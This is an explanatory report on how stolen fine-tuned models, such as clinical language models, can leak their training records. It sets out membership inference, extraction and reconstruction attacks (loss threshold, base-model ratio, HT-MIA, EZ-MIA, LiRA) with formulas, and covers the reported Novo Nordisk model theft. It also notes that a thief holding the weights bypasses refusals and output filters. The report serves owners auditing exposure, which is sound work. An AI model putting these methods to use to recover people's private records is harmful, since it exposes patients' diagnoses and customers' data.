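# What stolen domain-specific models reveal about the sensitive data they were trained on

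## How a trained model can carry information about its training records

Hospitals, banks and manufacturers train machine-learning models on their own records, such as clinical notes, scans, card transactions and production-line readings. The trained model is a file of numbers rather than a stored set of records, but someone with a copy can sometimes confirm whose records were used in training or get the model to reproduce passages from them. If a thief copies the file, the owner has to work out how much of the training data the theft exposed and whom to tell.

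### Training, fine-tuning and adapters

A clinic that wants software to draft its visit notes needs a language model, a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, often billions of numbers, and training is the search for good values. A training program feeds the model a stretch of real text and computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and moves on to the next stretch.

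Suppose one of the clinic's notes contains a phone number. At first the model gives the correct next digit a probability of 0.1, the same as a random guess among ten digits, so the loss is 2.30. If further training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. Learning to predict the phone number lowers the loss in the same way as learning to predict that metformin treats diabetes, and nothing in the training procedure marks the phone number as something to leave out.

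The clinic would most likely download a base model, which a company has already trained on a large body of general text, rather than train one from scratch. It would then fine-tune the model, meaning continue the training on its own notes. Researchers often say "continued pretraining" when the new material is raw documents and keep "fine-tuning" for worked examples, such as a record paired with its diagnosis. Both can leave traces of the data in the model. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, did nearly what the imaginary clinic does, on a larger scale. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a public model with about nine billion weights, for three passes over 378,035 notes on 26,948 patients of American family practices.

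The clinic would often leave the base model's weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small file of extra weights. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin tables to a large table of weights. A 2,000 by 2,000 table has four million entries, while two 2,000 by 16 tables have 64,000 in total. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction from Large Language Models* (2025) describes this kind of fine-tuning as common in industry. The adapter then holds whatever the model learned from the notes, and because the base model is public, a thief can download it and run the two together. The thief can also compare the model with and without the adapter. In *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on reports of drug side effects and used the untouched base model as a reference model, to measure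 how predictable a record is without the fine-tuning.

### Why models memorize

Training is meant to teach a model patterns that hold for new patients, but the model can also memorize parts of individual records. For the clinic, the first reason is that its dataset may be small relative to the model's capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured memorization in bits. By their definition, a model has memorized a record to the extent that the record compresses into a shorter code with the model's help than with the help of a reference model that captures only the general patterns. They trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. Models completely memorized datasets that fit within that capacity. When the data exceeded it, they shifted toward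 learning shared patterns and retained less of each example. The researchers did not test adapters, but if the figure carried over, an adapter with 20 million weights could hold about nine megabytes, or several thousand pages of plain text. That might be enough to hold a few years of notes from a small clinic.

Repeated passes over the training data increase memorization. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, fine-tuned a medical model on 10,000 inpatient records and measured after each pass how often it reproduced 30 consecutive tokens from them. The rate had climbed substantially by the third or fourth pass. Loss on held-out records kept improving until the seventh pass, when diagnostic accuracy also peaked and a careful developer would stop. The rate was 7.53 percent at that point and rose to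 11.61 percent by the tenth pass. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports the same early onset across several model families. An owner therefore cannot rule out memorization by showing that the model was not overtrained.

Duplication has the largest effect on whether a model reproduces its training text. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted the same 50 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of Gemma-2-2B, a small public model, and varied only the number of copies. They then gave the model the words that preceded each address or number and checked whether it produced the rest. The model reproduced none of them with one copy, 36 percent with five, 90 percent with ten and 98 percent with fifty. The number of copies needed varies, though.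 In a separate comparison, Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none at ten copies and 61.7 percent at fifty.

Clinical notes contain many such copies because doctors paste text from the last visit into the next one. Ronaghi and colleagues judged some passages in their model's output to be both clinically revealing and unique to one patient, and 37.5 percent of these occurred in more than one of that patient's notes. A chronically ill patient with many visits is therefore at greater risk of exposure than someone who came once.

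Rare records carry a separate risk because the general pattern a model learns does not predict them well. The loss on such a record falls only if the weights store something specific to it, whereas the pattern already predicts an ordinary record fairly well and leaves little to store. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) notes that such memorization can help a model handle rare or noisy cases, so developers cannot simply treat it as a defect to remove. It also puts some people at more risk than others. Nature Asia, summarizing a 2026 study of medical AI by Knolle, Menten, Jungmann and colleagues, lists patients with rare diseases and members of racial minorities among those more exposed to privacy attacks.

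### Memorized records and general patterns

A model can reveal something true about a patient without having retained anything about that patient. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) illustrates this with tuberculosis. A model should predict the disease for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and a sore knee merely because that same patient had tuberculosis in the training data. In the paper's own tests, the model often predicted HIV for a patient whose laboratory results showed a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. This probably isn't memorization, since low counts are common in people with HIV.

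The two cases differ in whether the model would have produced the same output if the clinic had left this person's record out of the training data. To approximate this test, Ronaghi and colleagues built a group of 400 patients for each of six sensitive diagnoses, half from the training data and half not, matched on age, sex and number of notes. Given only public facts such as age and occupation, the model did no better on the training patients than on the others. Given a name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice location, it did much better on the training patients, and only that gap counts as leakage from the records.

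Some literal memorization is also harmless. Li and colleagues examined long passages that one medical model had reproduced from its training text and found that 192 of them were the same website disclaimer.

### Four kinds of exposure

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record or person was in the training data. Extraction means making a generative model reproduce content from its training records. In attribute inference, the thief uses the model and partial knowledge of a person to learn something else about them. Reconstruction means rebuilding a training record, such as an image or a table row, from the model. The table gives invented examples.

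| Exposure | Clinic or hospital | Bank | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A man's record was in the data of an HIV clinic | A customer was in a dataset of loan defaulters | A supplier's batch was in a dataset of failed parts |
| Extraction | The model completes a sentence with a patient's phone number | The model prints part of a customer's complaint | The model prints steps from a confidential recipe |
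| Attribute inference | Age, medication and visit date yield a hidden diagnosis | Spending and postcode yield an undisclosed income | Known machine settings yield a secret temperature |
| Reconstruction | A recognizable copy of one chest X-ray | One row of the loan table | The sensor trace of one production run |

These attacks differ greatly in how much side information the thief must already have. Membership inference usually requires the whole candidate record. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), which brought the attack to machine learning, the attacker already has the record and learns only that it was in the training data. Whether that harms anyone depends on the dataset. *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data* (2021) describes a study in which no field records HIV status because every participant has HIV, so confirming that a person took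 part reveals their diagnosis. Confirming that a person is in a general practice's dataset reveals only that they once saw a doctor there.

*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) objects that researchers' tests rarely capture this harm. If the training data and the comparison group both come from lung-cancer patients, the tester already knows everyone's diagnosis, so a correct answer reveals nothing new. This criticism of the tests is fair, but it is less reassuring for the HIV clinic, because an employer or a former spouse with the stolen model would be asking about someone whose diagnosis they did not know. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, go further and call these attacks a weak threat under realistic conditions. However, they reviewed attacks that only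 query a classifier, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that having the model's weights makes more powerful attacks possible.

Extraction can start from much less, sometimes just the words before a phone number or the contents of an appointment reminder, and the output may be readable text that includes a name. Li and colleagues counted 3,192 pieces of protected health information, mostly dates, ages and names, in 10,000 outputs of one fine-tuned model. For attribute inference, the thief needs some facts about the target. More facts generally give better guesses, although part of the improvement comes from ordinary medical reasoning. If the guess exposes a diagnosis, the target may face discrimination by insurers and employers, or violence at home, according to Ronaghi and colleagues.

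Reconstruction attacks vary the most in what the attacker needs to start with. NIST describes one attack that recovers a record if the attacker already has every other record in the training set, and another that recovers training data from the weights alone for some simple networks. A reconstructed record harms a person if someone can link it to them.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. Morris and colleagues found that membership inference scored 0.97 out of 1 on some models from which extraction recovered nothing. Noor and colleagues found that a strong membership test was close to useless for predicting which of their planted secrets extraction would recover. An owner therefore has to test for each separately.

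### How to read a success rate

Most attacks give each candidate a score, and the attacker labels those above a chosen cutoff as members. AUC does not depend on the cutoff. It is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers also use AUC to measure how well scores separate patients who have a diagnosis from those who do not. In the study by Ronaghi and colleagues, this AUC averaged 0.53 with public facts and 0.74 with appointment details. With those details, it was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data than for matched patients outside it, and for HIV the difference was 0.32.

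*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) recommends measuring the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, because an average can hide the people most exposed to an attack. The auditor sets a cutoff so strict that it wrongly flags, say, one non-member in a thousand, then counts the share of members it still catches. *ImpMIA* (2025) compares two attacks on an image classifier, both with an AUC of about 0.81. At a very low false-positive rate, one still identified 2.76 percent of members and the other far fewer.

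Positive predictive value answers what a thief would actually ask: if the attack says yes, how often is it right? That depends on how many of the candidates were members to begin with. Writing *p* for that share, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate, Jebreel and colleagues use the formula

PPV = (*p* × TPR) / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR).

Suppose the thief tests all 100,000 adults in a town where 1,000 were patients of the clinic, using an attack that correctly flags 20 percent of patients and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 200 patients and 990 other people, so 17 percent of the people it flags were patients. If the thief has side information that narrows the town to a shortlist on which half the people were patients, the same attack on the same model raises that figure to 95 percent.

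The same caution applies to published results. Ronaghi and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 1.00 for HIV with appointment details, in a test group where 45.5 percent of people had HIV. Only 0.99 percent of all their training patients had it, and in that group an error rate too small to show up in a test of 200 people could produce many false diagnoses.

### The questions after a theft

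An owner who has lost a model can take the questions in this order, since each answer narrows the next.

1. What does the thief hold: full weights, an adapter, or the training files as well? Early reports may not settle it. The group that claimed to have robbed the drug maker Novo Nordisk listed "internal AI model information" in its haul, as The Straits Times reported in *Novo Nordisk hack claims $32m extortion attempt* (2026).
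2. Can the thief confirm that a particular person's record was in the training data, and what would that reveal?
3. Which people are most exposed, given how often their details recur and how unusual their records are?
4. Can the thief recover text, infer hidden facts or rebuild records, and with what side information?
5. Did the training use differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one unit of data can change the result, and did that unit cover a whole patient or a single note?
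6. Does the law treat the stolen weights as personal data, and whom must the owner notify?

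## Establishing what the thief holds

A stolen model is usually a folder of files, some of which expose far more than others. A few may contain training records that anyone can open and read, while extracting information about a patient from a file of weights takes effort. The owner therefore starts by listing every file the thief copied, using storage and download logs if they exist. Opening each file is also worthwhile, because one called "model" can contain a table of patients.

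### The files and what they expose

The sizes in this table assume a language model with nine billion weights, stored at two bytes each, and an adapter with 20 million.

| File | How to recognize it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | About 18 GB | Unlimited use of the model and every attack on it |
| Adapter | About 40 MB, with a settings file that usually names the base model | The same as full weights, if the thief can get the base model |
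| Intermediate checkpoints | Several near-copies of the weights, numbered by training step | How the model changed during training |
| Optimizer state | Often several times the size of the weights | Running averages of recent training updates |
| Logs and settings | Small text files | Dataset names, number of passes, sometimes sample records |
| Retrieval index | Passages of text beside long lists of numbers | The passages themselves |
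| Nearest-neighbor, support-vector and some tabular models | Often a single file | Some or all of the training rows |

A thief who has a retrieval index, which a language model uses to look things up, may be able to read the clinic's notes without any attack. To build the index, software cuts the notes into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a doctor asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and pastes them into the model's input. Because it needs the passages for this, it normally keeps them as plain text. An index that stores only the numbers is safer, but an attacker can still train another model to turn them back into approximate text.

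Some older prediction methods also keep records by design. A nearest-neighbor model classifies a new patient by finding the most similar past patients, so the saved model is the dataset. A support-vector machine separates two groups, such as fraudulent and honest transactions, with a boundary defined by the training records that lie closest to it or on the wrong side. In the common versions with a curved boundary, the software saves those records, which tend to be borderline and unusual cases, in the model file.

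Some newer models for tables, such as TabPFN, normally take the customer's labeled rows as input each time they run, much as a chatbot takes a pasted document, instead of adjusting their weights to the data. A saved copy that is ready to run therefore has to include those rows or fetch them from elsewhere. The software may have rescaled the values in any of these files, but it often saves the scaling settings too. The owner should count any rows in the stolen files as copied records, regardless of what an attack on the weights could reveal.

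A stolen adapter calls for the same response as stolen full weights if its base model is public. If the vendor keeps the base model private, the adapter will not run unless someone steals the base model too. An adapter's theft is also easy to miss because the file is small. At 40 MB, it is about the size of ten phone photographs.

Logs and settings can reveal sensitive information, though they are easy to dismiss. Engineers sometimes print a few training examples to check that the data loaded correctly, and those examples stay in the log. A log can also include the name of the hospital department, product line or customer group behind a dataset, which an attacker can use in later attacks.

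The optimizer state is harder to judge. Adam, a common training method, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. A gradient measures how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. With the usual settings, the average of the gradients mostly reflects the last ten or so updates, so it retains some information about the records used in them.

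Researchers have rebuilt images from gradients in federated learning, in which several organizations train one model together and exchange updates instead of records. *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (Rashid, Dasu et al., 2026) points out that such attacks are more limited for text and apply much less when the attacker sees only the combined result of several updates. An optimizer's running average also combines gradients from many training steps, so it probably adds only a little to the danger from the weights.

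### What holding the weights adds to queries

If the clinic had offered its model only through a web page that returned text, an outsider who wanted a patient's phone number could ask for it and read the answer. A thief with white-box access can instead feed the model a sentence containing each possible number and calculate the exact probability of every digit. If the right number ranks third among ten million candidates, a casual user will probably never see it, but the thief can find it within three guesses. Rashid and colleagues measure this using exposure, which is how much easier the model makes it to guess a planted secret.

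The owner also can't see how the thief uses the model. At a limit of 1,000 queries a day, testing one record for each of 100,000 townspeople would take 100 days, which would give a careful operator time to notice. A thief running the model on their own hardware has no query limit. A service's operator can also check the query logs afterwards to see what an abuser asked and what the model answered. The owner of a stolen model has no such logs, and so has to assess the theft by what the model could reveal, without ever finding out what anyone learned.

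A thief who holds the weights can also compute gradients, which some attacks use to measure how much training on a particular record would change the model. The thief can change the weights too, for instance by training the model further to bring out memorized text. Refusals taught to a model do not stop someone who holds its weights. The filters that a service runs on the model's answers do not stop the thief either, because they are separate programs that the thief can leave out.

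Nobody can repair the thief's copy of a model, even if the operator repairs its own service, so an attack published in 2030 will still work on a model stolen in 2026. This matters most for records that stay sensitive for a long time. A phone number may go out of use within a few years, but an inherited disease stays sensitive for life and may also concern the patient's children.

### Whether the weights reveal more than the outputs

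NIST's view that holding the weights makes more powerful attacks possible sounds obvious, but for membership inference researchers disagree about it. Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argued that the best possible attack needs only the model's loss on the candidate record. They treated training as partly random and assumed that the probability of ending at a particular set of weights falls exponentially as the total loss on the training records rises. In simplified form, if a record was as likely as not to be in the training data beforehand, their result is

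log-odds of membership = (τ − ℓ) / T.

Here ℓ is the model's loss on the record, τ is roughly the loss to expect from models trained without it, and T measures how random the training was. If τ is 2.30, ℓ is 0.11 and T is 1, the log-odds that the record was in the data are 2.19, a probability of about 90 percent. The weights enter the formula only through ℓ. Whatever else they encode about other records is equally likely whether or not this record was in the data, so it cancels out. An outsider who could get the exact loss from a query service would therefore do as well as the thief. The likelihood-ratio attack also compares the loss with that of models trained without the record.

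Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reject the assumption about where training ends up. The usual training procedure, stochastic gradient descent, updates the weights on small random batches, which introduces randomness that depends on the data. They show that the earlier result does not hold for this kind of training and that the best attack does need the weights. Their attack uses the record's gradient and the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradients change as the weights move. This takes a lot of computation, since a full table of the curvature for an adapter with 20 million weights would have 400 trillion entries. The attack avoids writing the table out, but they still tested it on small models.

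Suri and colleagues seem to have the stronger theoretical argument, because their analysis fits the way developers actually train models. The practical gain for a thief with a large language model is still uncertain. Even if the older result holds, it offers an owner little reassurance, because it assumes that the outsider can get the exact loss. Many services return only text or a label, so stealing the weights would still improve the attack. The dispute also concerns only membership inference, and a thief can use the weights for other things.

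### Comparing the model with its base

When a company fine-tunes a public base model, the difference between the two sets of weights comes entirely from the fine-tuning. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the training data an attacker could work out from that difference. They assumed that the attacker knows the developer's training method and number of training steps. Stolen logs and settings would supply both.

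Their method, SELECT, does not generate the missing records. It searches a large public collection for documents that would have had a similar effect on the base model. For each document *x*, it calculates *u*(*x*), the small change to the weights that training on *x* would cause, and compares this with the change that the real fine-tuning made:

score(*x*) = *u*(*x*) · (fine-tuned weights − base weights).

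The score is high when the two changes point in the same direction. SELECT adds documents one at a time and takes account of those already chosen, because taking the highest-scoring documents gave a set of near-duplicates. On one task, a model trained on that set did worse than one trained on random documents. For classification tasks, the fine-tuned model also supplies the labels.

To test the method, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples per task, then used SELECT to choose 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. They trained the base model on these passages and compared the result with training on random passages and on the real data. On AG News, a task of sorting news stories into four topics, accuracy was about 65 percent with random passages, 80 percent with the chosen passages, and 88 percent with the real data. For MSMARCO, a collection of web pages, they measured perplexity,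 which is lower when a model predicts text better. It was 3.3 with random passages, 2.3 with the chosen passages, and 2.0 with the real data.

| Task | Measure | Random passages | SELECT | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | Accuracy | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia, 14 categories | Accuracy | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB, 2 categories | Accuracy | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
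| MSMARCO, 3-billion-weight model | Perplexity | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| MSMARCO, 1-billion-weight model | Perplexity | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

These results suggest a greater risk to trade secrets than to privacy. A competitor with the stolen weights might build a substitute dataset and train a passable imitation of the model. But the substitute consists of public text, and in the MSMARCO test it shared no more vocabulary with the real data than random passages did. It is also unclear how much of the improvement depended on the weights. With the smaller MSMARCO model, a simpler method that picked the most predictable passages reached a perplexity of 2.63, almost the same as SELECT's.

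A thief who had a list of candidate patient records could try running the same search over that list instead of Wikipedia. That would come close to membership inference, and Morris and colleagues did not test it.

The difference between the models can also reveal what the fine-tuning was about. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran the same unrelated text through a base model and its fine-tuned version and recorded their activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes text. They averaged the difference over the first few tokens and added it to the model's activations during text generation. The model then produced text resembling the fine-tuning data in format and general content. The effect weakened when they mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. A general clinic's topic is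 hardly a secret, but a manufacturer may not want a rival to know which unreleased product its engineers have been writing about.

Rashid and colleagues found a related pattern in the weights. When they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small public language model, on ordinary English sentences, the weights changed about evenly across its 12 blocks of layers. Phone numbers, passwords, card numbers and medical prescriptions caused large changes in one type of layer in the last few blocks. Three other models showed similarly uneven changes, as long as the sensitive text was unlike the rest of the training data. A thief could use the pattern to decide which weights to tamper with. An owner could check for it as a rough warning that the model has stored this kind of text, though it would not show whose data it was.

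### Checkpoints saved during training

Training software periodically saves a copy of the weights in case the run crashes, and developers often leave these checkpoints in the folder with the finished model. Rashid and colleagues found that in federated learning, such intermediate snapshots can leak more than the final model. Only some participants contribute to each round, so traces of one participant's text can be strongest just after that participant contributes and fade as the model trains on other people's data. An attacker who kept snapshots from several rounds could use the ones with the strongest traces.

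They counted a reconstruction as successful if the model, given the words before a sensitive item, reproduced the item exactly. Their highest success rates were 63 percent, when the attacker altered the weights after training to strengthen memorization, and 71 percent, when the attacker tampered with the weights during training. A thief who copies the files afterwards can't interfere with the training. The 63 percent figure is closer to the situation after a theft, but it reflects the alteration as well as the checkpoints, so it doesn't measure leakage from untouched checkpoints.

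It is also unclear how far the finding applies to a clinic that trains a model by itself. Every training pass then covers all the notes, so the model has little time to forget any patient's text. The model that Li and colleagues trained on inpatient records was still memorizing more at its tenth pass, which suggests that the last checkpoint would often be the most revealing. An earlier checkpoint could matter more if the clinic trained on one group of patients first and another later, or if it removed some patients' records partway through and continued training. In the second case, the finished model might reveal little about patients whose details are still in an earlier checkpoint.

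A thief can also use a full series of checkpoints to isolate stages of training, because the difference between two checkpoints reflects only the training in between. Morris and colleagues had just the starting and final weights, which they called a "significant disadvantage", so they made artificial checkpoints by blending the two. A thief with real checkpoints could skip that step. An owner who finds checkpoints on the list of stolen files should test several of them, including any from before a deletion.

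### The Novo Nordisk theft

A 2026 theft at Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic and Wegovy, shows how hard it can be to establish what a thief holds. On 11 June, Novo Nordisk (2026) announced that someone had copied non-public data, including personal data, from a limited number of its systems. Its *Incident update* for clinical-trial patients lists what the copied records could include: a random patient code, trial participation, sex, year of birth, biomarkers, other health data, and lifestyle factors such as smoking and alcohol use. The company said the thief did not get the information linking codes to names. It also warned health professionals that their names and contact details might be exposed, according to Information Age's *Ozempic maker Novo Nordisk hit with $US25m ransom*. Neither the announcement nor the update mentions AI models.

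The claims about models come from FulcrumSec, an extortion group that demanded $25 million. *Hacking Group Claims Major Hack of Novo Nordisk And Attempted Extortion* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the group claimed to have spent more than two months in Novo Nordisk's networks, and that Reuters could not immediately verify the data it posted. The group said it took 33 trained models and 75 datasets from the company's account on Hugging Face, a platform for storing and sharing models. These made up 1.06 of the 1.3 terabytes it claimed to have taken. Information Age reported that the group released three of the models as samples: one for chemistry, one for images of cells, and one that handles both chemicals and peptides. The hackers admitted that they did not understand most of what the models could do.

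Even the list of files is uncertain. The HIPAA Journal's *Hackers Claim Responsibility for Novo Nordisk Cyberattack* (2026) reports that the hackers claimed over 30 models and 73 datasets. *FulcrumSec Targets Novo Nordisk, Leaks Clinical and Research Data* (Paganini, 2026) describes another inventory, with a 16.7 GB checkpoint of a model for text, images and gene activity, about 407 MB of biological and chemical training data, and complete logs of 113 training runs. Paganini attributes this inventory to FulcrumSec, but another account attributes it to a different group. A hacker called TheUSERS007 also claimed a separate break-in aimed at AI files, which Novo Nordisk had not acknowledged when pharmaphorum published *Hacking ring seeks to extort Novo Nordisk after cyberattack*.

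If the claims are true, much of the stolen material has little to do with patients. A model trained on chemical structures has no patient records to leak. The 16.7 GB checkpoint is harder to classify because gene-activity data can come from patients or laboratory-grown cells, and the published description does not make clear which. To find out, the company would have to trace each model back to its datasets, and the thief might be able to do the same with the logs. If the thief also has a model's training dataset, attacking the model would reveal nothing more about the records in it.

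The thief could still use the confirmed patient records against any model that the company trained on the same trials, by using membership inference to test whether those records were in the training data. The records have no names, and Novo Nordisk does not believe the incident enables anyone to identify the participants. That may prove right for most of them. But the risk also depends on what other breaches have exposed, because criminals combine data from many breaches to build profiles of their targets, as the security officer Nathan Wenzler warned in Scientific American's *Ozempic maker Novo Nordisk breach exposed patients’ clinical trial data*.

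FulcrumSec later published a second batch, which it described as 30 models, 70 datasets and about half a terabyte of microscope images of cells, according to Paubox's *Fulcrumsec leaks Novo Nordisk's alleged AI and ML ecosystem*. The group said that Chinese buyers had shown interest but that it preferred to release the files openly. If the files are genuine, anyone who downloads them can run the attacks, so Novo Nordisk can no longer assume it faces one thief with limited skills. Apart from the legal duty to notify people, the company faces a proposed class action in the United States. Law360's *Novo Nordisk Sued Over Data Hack Tied To Extortionist Group* describes it as a negligence case over the health information of patients and employees.

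Few thefts of specialized models seem to have been publicly confirmed, though companies may have lost such models without noticing or without having to announce it. Most of the evidence about what a thief could learn therefore comes from experiments in which researchers train a model themselves and then attack it.

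## Testing whether a person's record was in the training data

Suppose the thief has the clinic's model and a copy of one man's discharge letter from another breach. To find out whether the clinic trained on that letter, the thief runs it through the model and checks whether the model predicts the text better than it would if the letter had not been in its training data. That baseline is hard to estimate, and membership inference attacks differ mainly in how they estimate it.

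### The loss threshold

In the simplest attack, the thief makes no such estimate and just runs the letter through the model and takes the average loss over its tokens. If the loss is below a chosen cutoff, the thief concludes that the letter was in the training data. This works to some extent because training lowers the loss on training records more than on other records.

But a routine note about well-controlled blood pressure has a low loss even in a model that never trained on it, while an unusual case may still have a high loss after several training passes. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* shows how unreliable this makes the loss attack. On an image classifier, the attack correctly judged whether an image was in the training data 60 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Of the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been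 most reliable, only 48 percent were in the training data. None of the 1 percent with the highest loss were. A loss threshold is therefore much better for ruling a record out than for confirming that it was in the training data.

### Comparing the model with its base

An attacker can correct for easy and hard text by running the same letter through a reference model. For a fine-tuned model, the base model is a convenient choice, since it has the same design and never saw the clinic's notes. The ratio attack divides one loss by the other:

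ratio = loss under the fine-tuned model / loss under the base model.

For example, a routine note might have a loss of 1.0 under the clinic's model and 1.25 under the base model, a ratio of 0.80, while an unusual note has losses of 1.8 and 3.6, a ratio of 0.50. A loss threshold would rank the routine note as the more likely member because its loss under the clinic's model is lower, but the ratio attack ranks the unusual note higher because fine-tuning halved its loss. The attack requires running each note once through each model, with no training.

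Averaging over every token still wastes information. After "500", both models may already give "mg" a high probability, so fine-tuning can't raise it much further. A rare drug name or an odd finding leaves much more room. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (Jawad, Xiao and Wu, 2026) therefore introduces HT-MIA, an attack that uses only the 20% of tokens to which the fine-tuned model gives the lowest probabilities, with a minimum of 20 tokens and a maximum of 30. The score is the fraction of these tokens that became more likely after fine-tuning, so 24 out of 30 gives 0.8. A higher score suggests that the record was in the training data.

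EZ-MIA, introduced in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026), selects tokens differently, keeping every position where the fine-tuned model's top guess was wrong. It then divides the total increase in log-probability at those positions, relative to the base model, by the total decrease. Unlike HT-MIA, it takes the size of each change into account. In Jawad and colleagues' comparison, HT-MIA often did worse than EZ-MIA at low false-positive rates.

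All these comparisons work token by token, so the two models must split text into tokens in the same way. When they don't, HT-MIA does little better than guessing. This protects an owner whose vendor keeps the base model private, unless a public relative of that model uses the same tokens. If the base model is public, the thief can use it for the comparison, and its tokens will match exactly.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

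The base model is an imperfect reference because it was not trained on any clinic notes. The attacker would rather know how the clinic's model would treat this record if it had been trained on all the same data except this record. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* introduced the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which estimates this by training many imitations of the stolen model, known as shadow models.

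1. Collect data similar to the clinic's and train shadow models on random parts of it, half of them with the target record included and half without.
2. Record the probability *p* that each shadow model gives to the correct answer for the target record, and transform it with φ = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The transformed values roughly follow a bell curve, which the raw probabilities do not.
3. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of φ for the models trained with the record (μ_in, σ_in) and for those trained without it (μ_out, σ_out).
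4. Compute φ for the stolen model and compare how well it fits each curve.

Writing N(φ; μ, σ²) for the height of a bell curve at φ, the score is

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²).

Take a model that predicts a diagnosis and gives one patient's correct diagnosis a probability of 0.982, so φ is 4. Shadow models trained with this patient's record average 3.5, those trained without it average 1, and both standard deviations are 1. Then

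Λ = exp(−(4 − 3.5)² / 2) / exp(−(4 − 1)² / 2) = exp(4.375) ≈ 79.

The stolen model's confidence is about 79 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not. For an easier record, the attacker might learn almost nothing from the same confidence. If the two averages were 4.2 and 4.0, for example, Λ would be 0.98.

Training new models for every target takes a lot of computation, so an offline version uses only shadow models trained without the record. It estimates how often such models would, by chance, be at least as confident as the model under attack. In the example, 4 is three standard deviations above the mean of 1, and a score at least that high occurs about 1.3 times in a thousand. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the offline version found at most 20 percent fewer members than the full attack.

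LiRA did much better than the loss threshold on images. With 256 shadow models and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, it found 8.4 percent of the members of one image dataset, while the loss threshold found none. The gain was smaller for text. On a GPT-2 model that had made 20 passes over Wikipedia articles, LiRA found 1.4 percent of members, while simply subtracting the average loss of models trained without the record found 1.1 percent. A thief attacking a language model may therefore gain more from having a reference model than from using a sophisticated statistical test.

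Training the shadow models also requires data that resembles the clinic's. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that real attackers rarely have such data when the training data is private. A thief who also took training files might have it, and the model's owner always does, so LiRA is better suited to a privacy audit than to most thieves.

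Researchers are still improving on LiRA. Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, note that LiRA applies one cutoff to every record even though records still differ after its correction. Their attack compares each record's score with those of other people's records and combines the comparisons. They report that it finds over 25 percent more training-set members than strong earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. They designed it for classifiers, and it requires an attacker with access to similar data who can copy the training method.

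### Results on clinical language models

*Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu, 2021) is an early study that used real hospital notes. The researchers trained three small language models for four passes over notes from American hospitals, including a public set covering about 46,000 patients. They measured leakage as the attack's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. Leakage was highest for GPT-2, at about 7 percentage points, and was about 2 points for a smaller model.

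The 7 points came from a white-box attack that used gradients. It beat the loss attack, but the loss attack only applied a threshold to the loss, without a reference model. The result therefore can't show whether access to the weights improves a well-calibrated attack, which Sablayrolles and Suri disagree about. The researchers also had to train the attack on records whose membership they already knew, and a thief may not have such records.

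In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), Nemecek, Yun and colleagues tested Llemr, an existing model that answers questions about a patient's electronic health record. They took 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data (members) and 10,000 from the data its developers had held out for evaluation (non-members). The average loss was 1.96 for members and 2.22 for non-members, but the two groups overlapped so much that the loss attack reached an AUC of only 0.54. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of non-members (100 pairs), the attack correctly flagged 1.46 percent of members (146 pairs).

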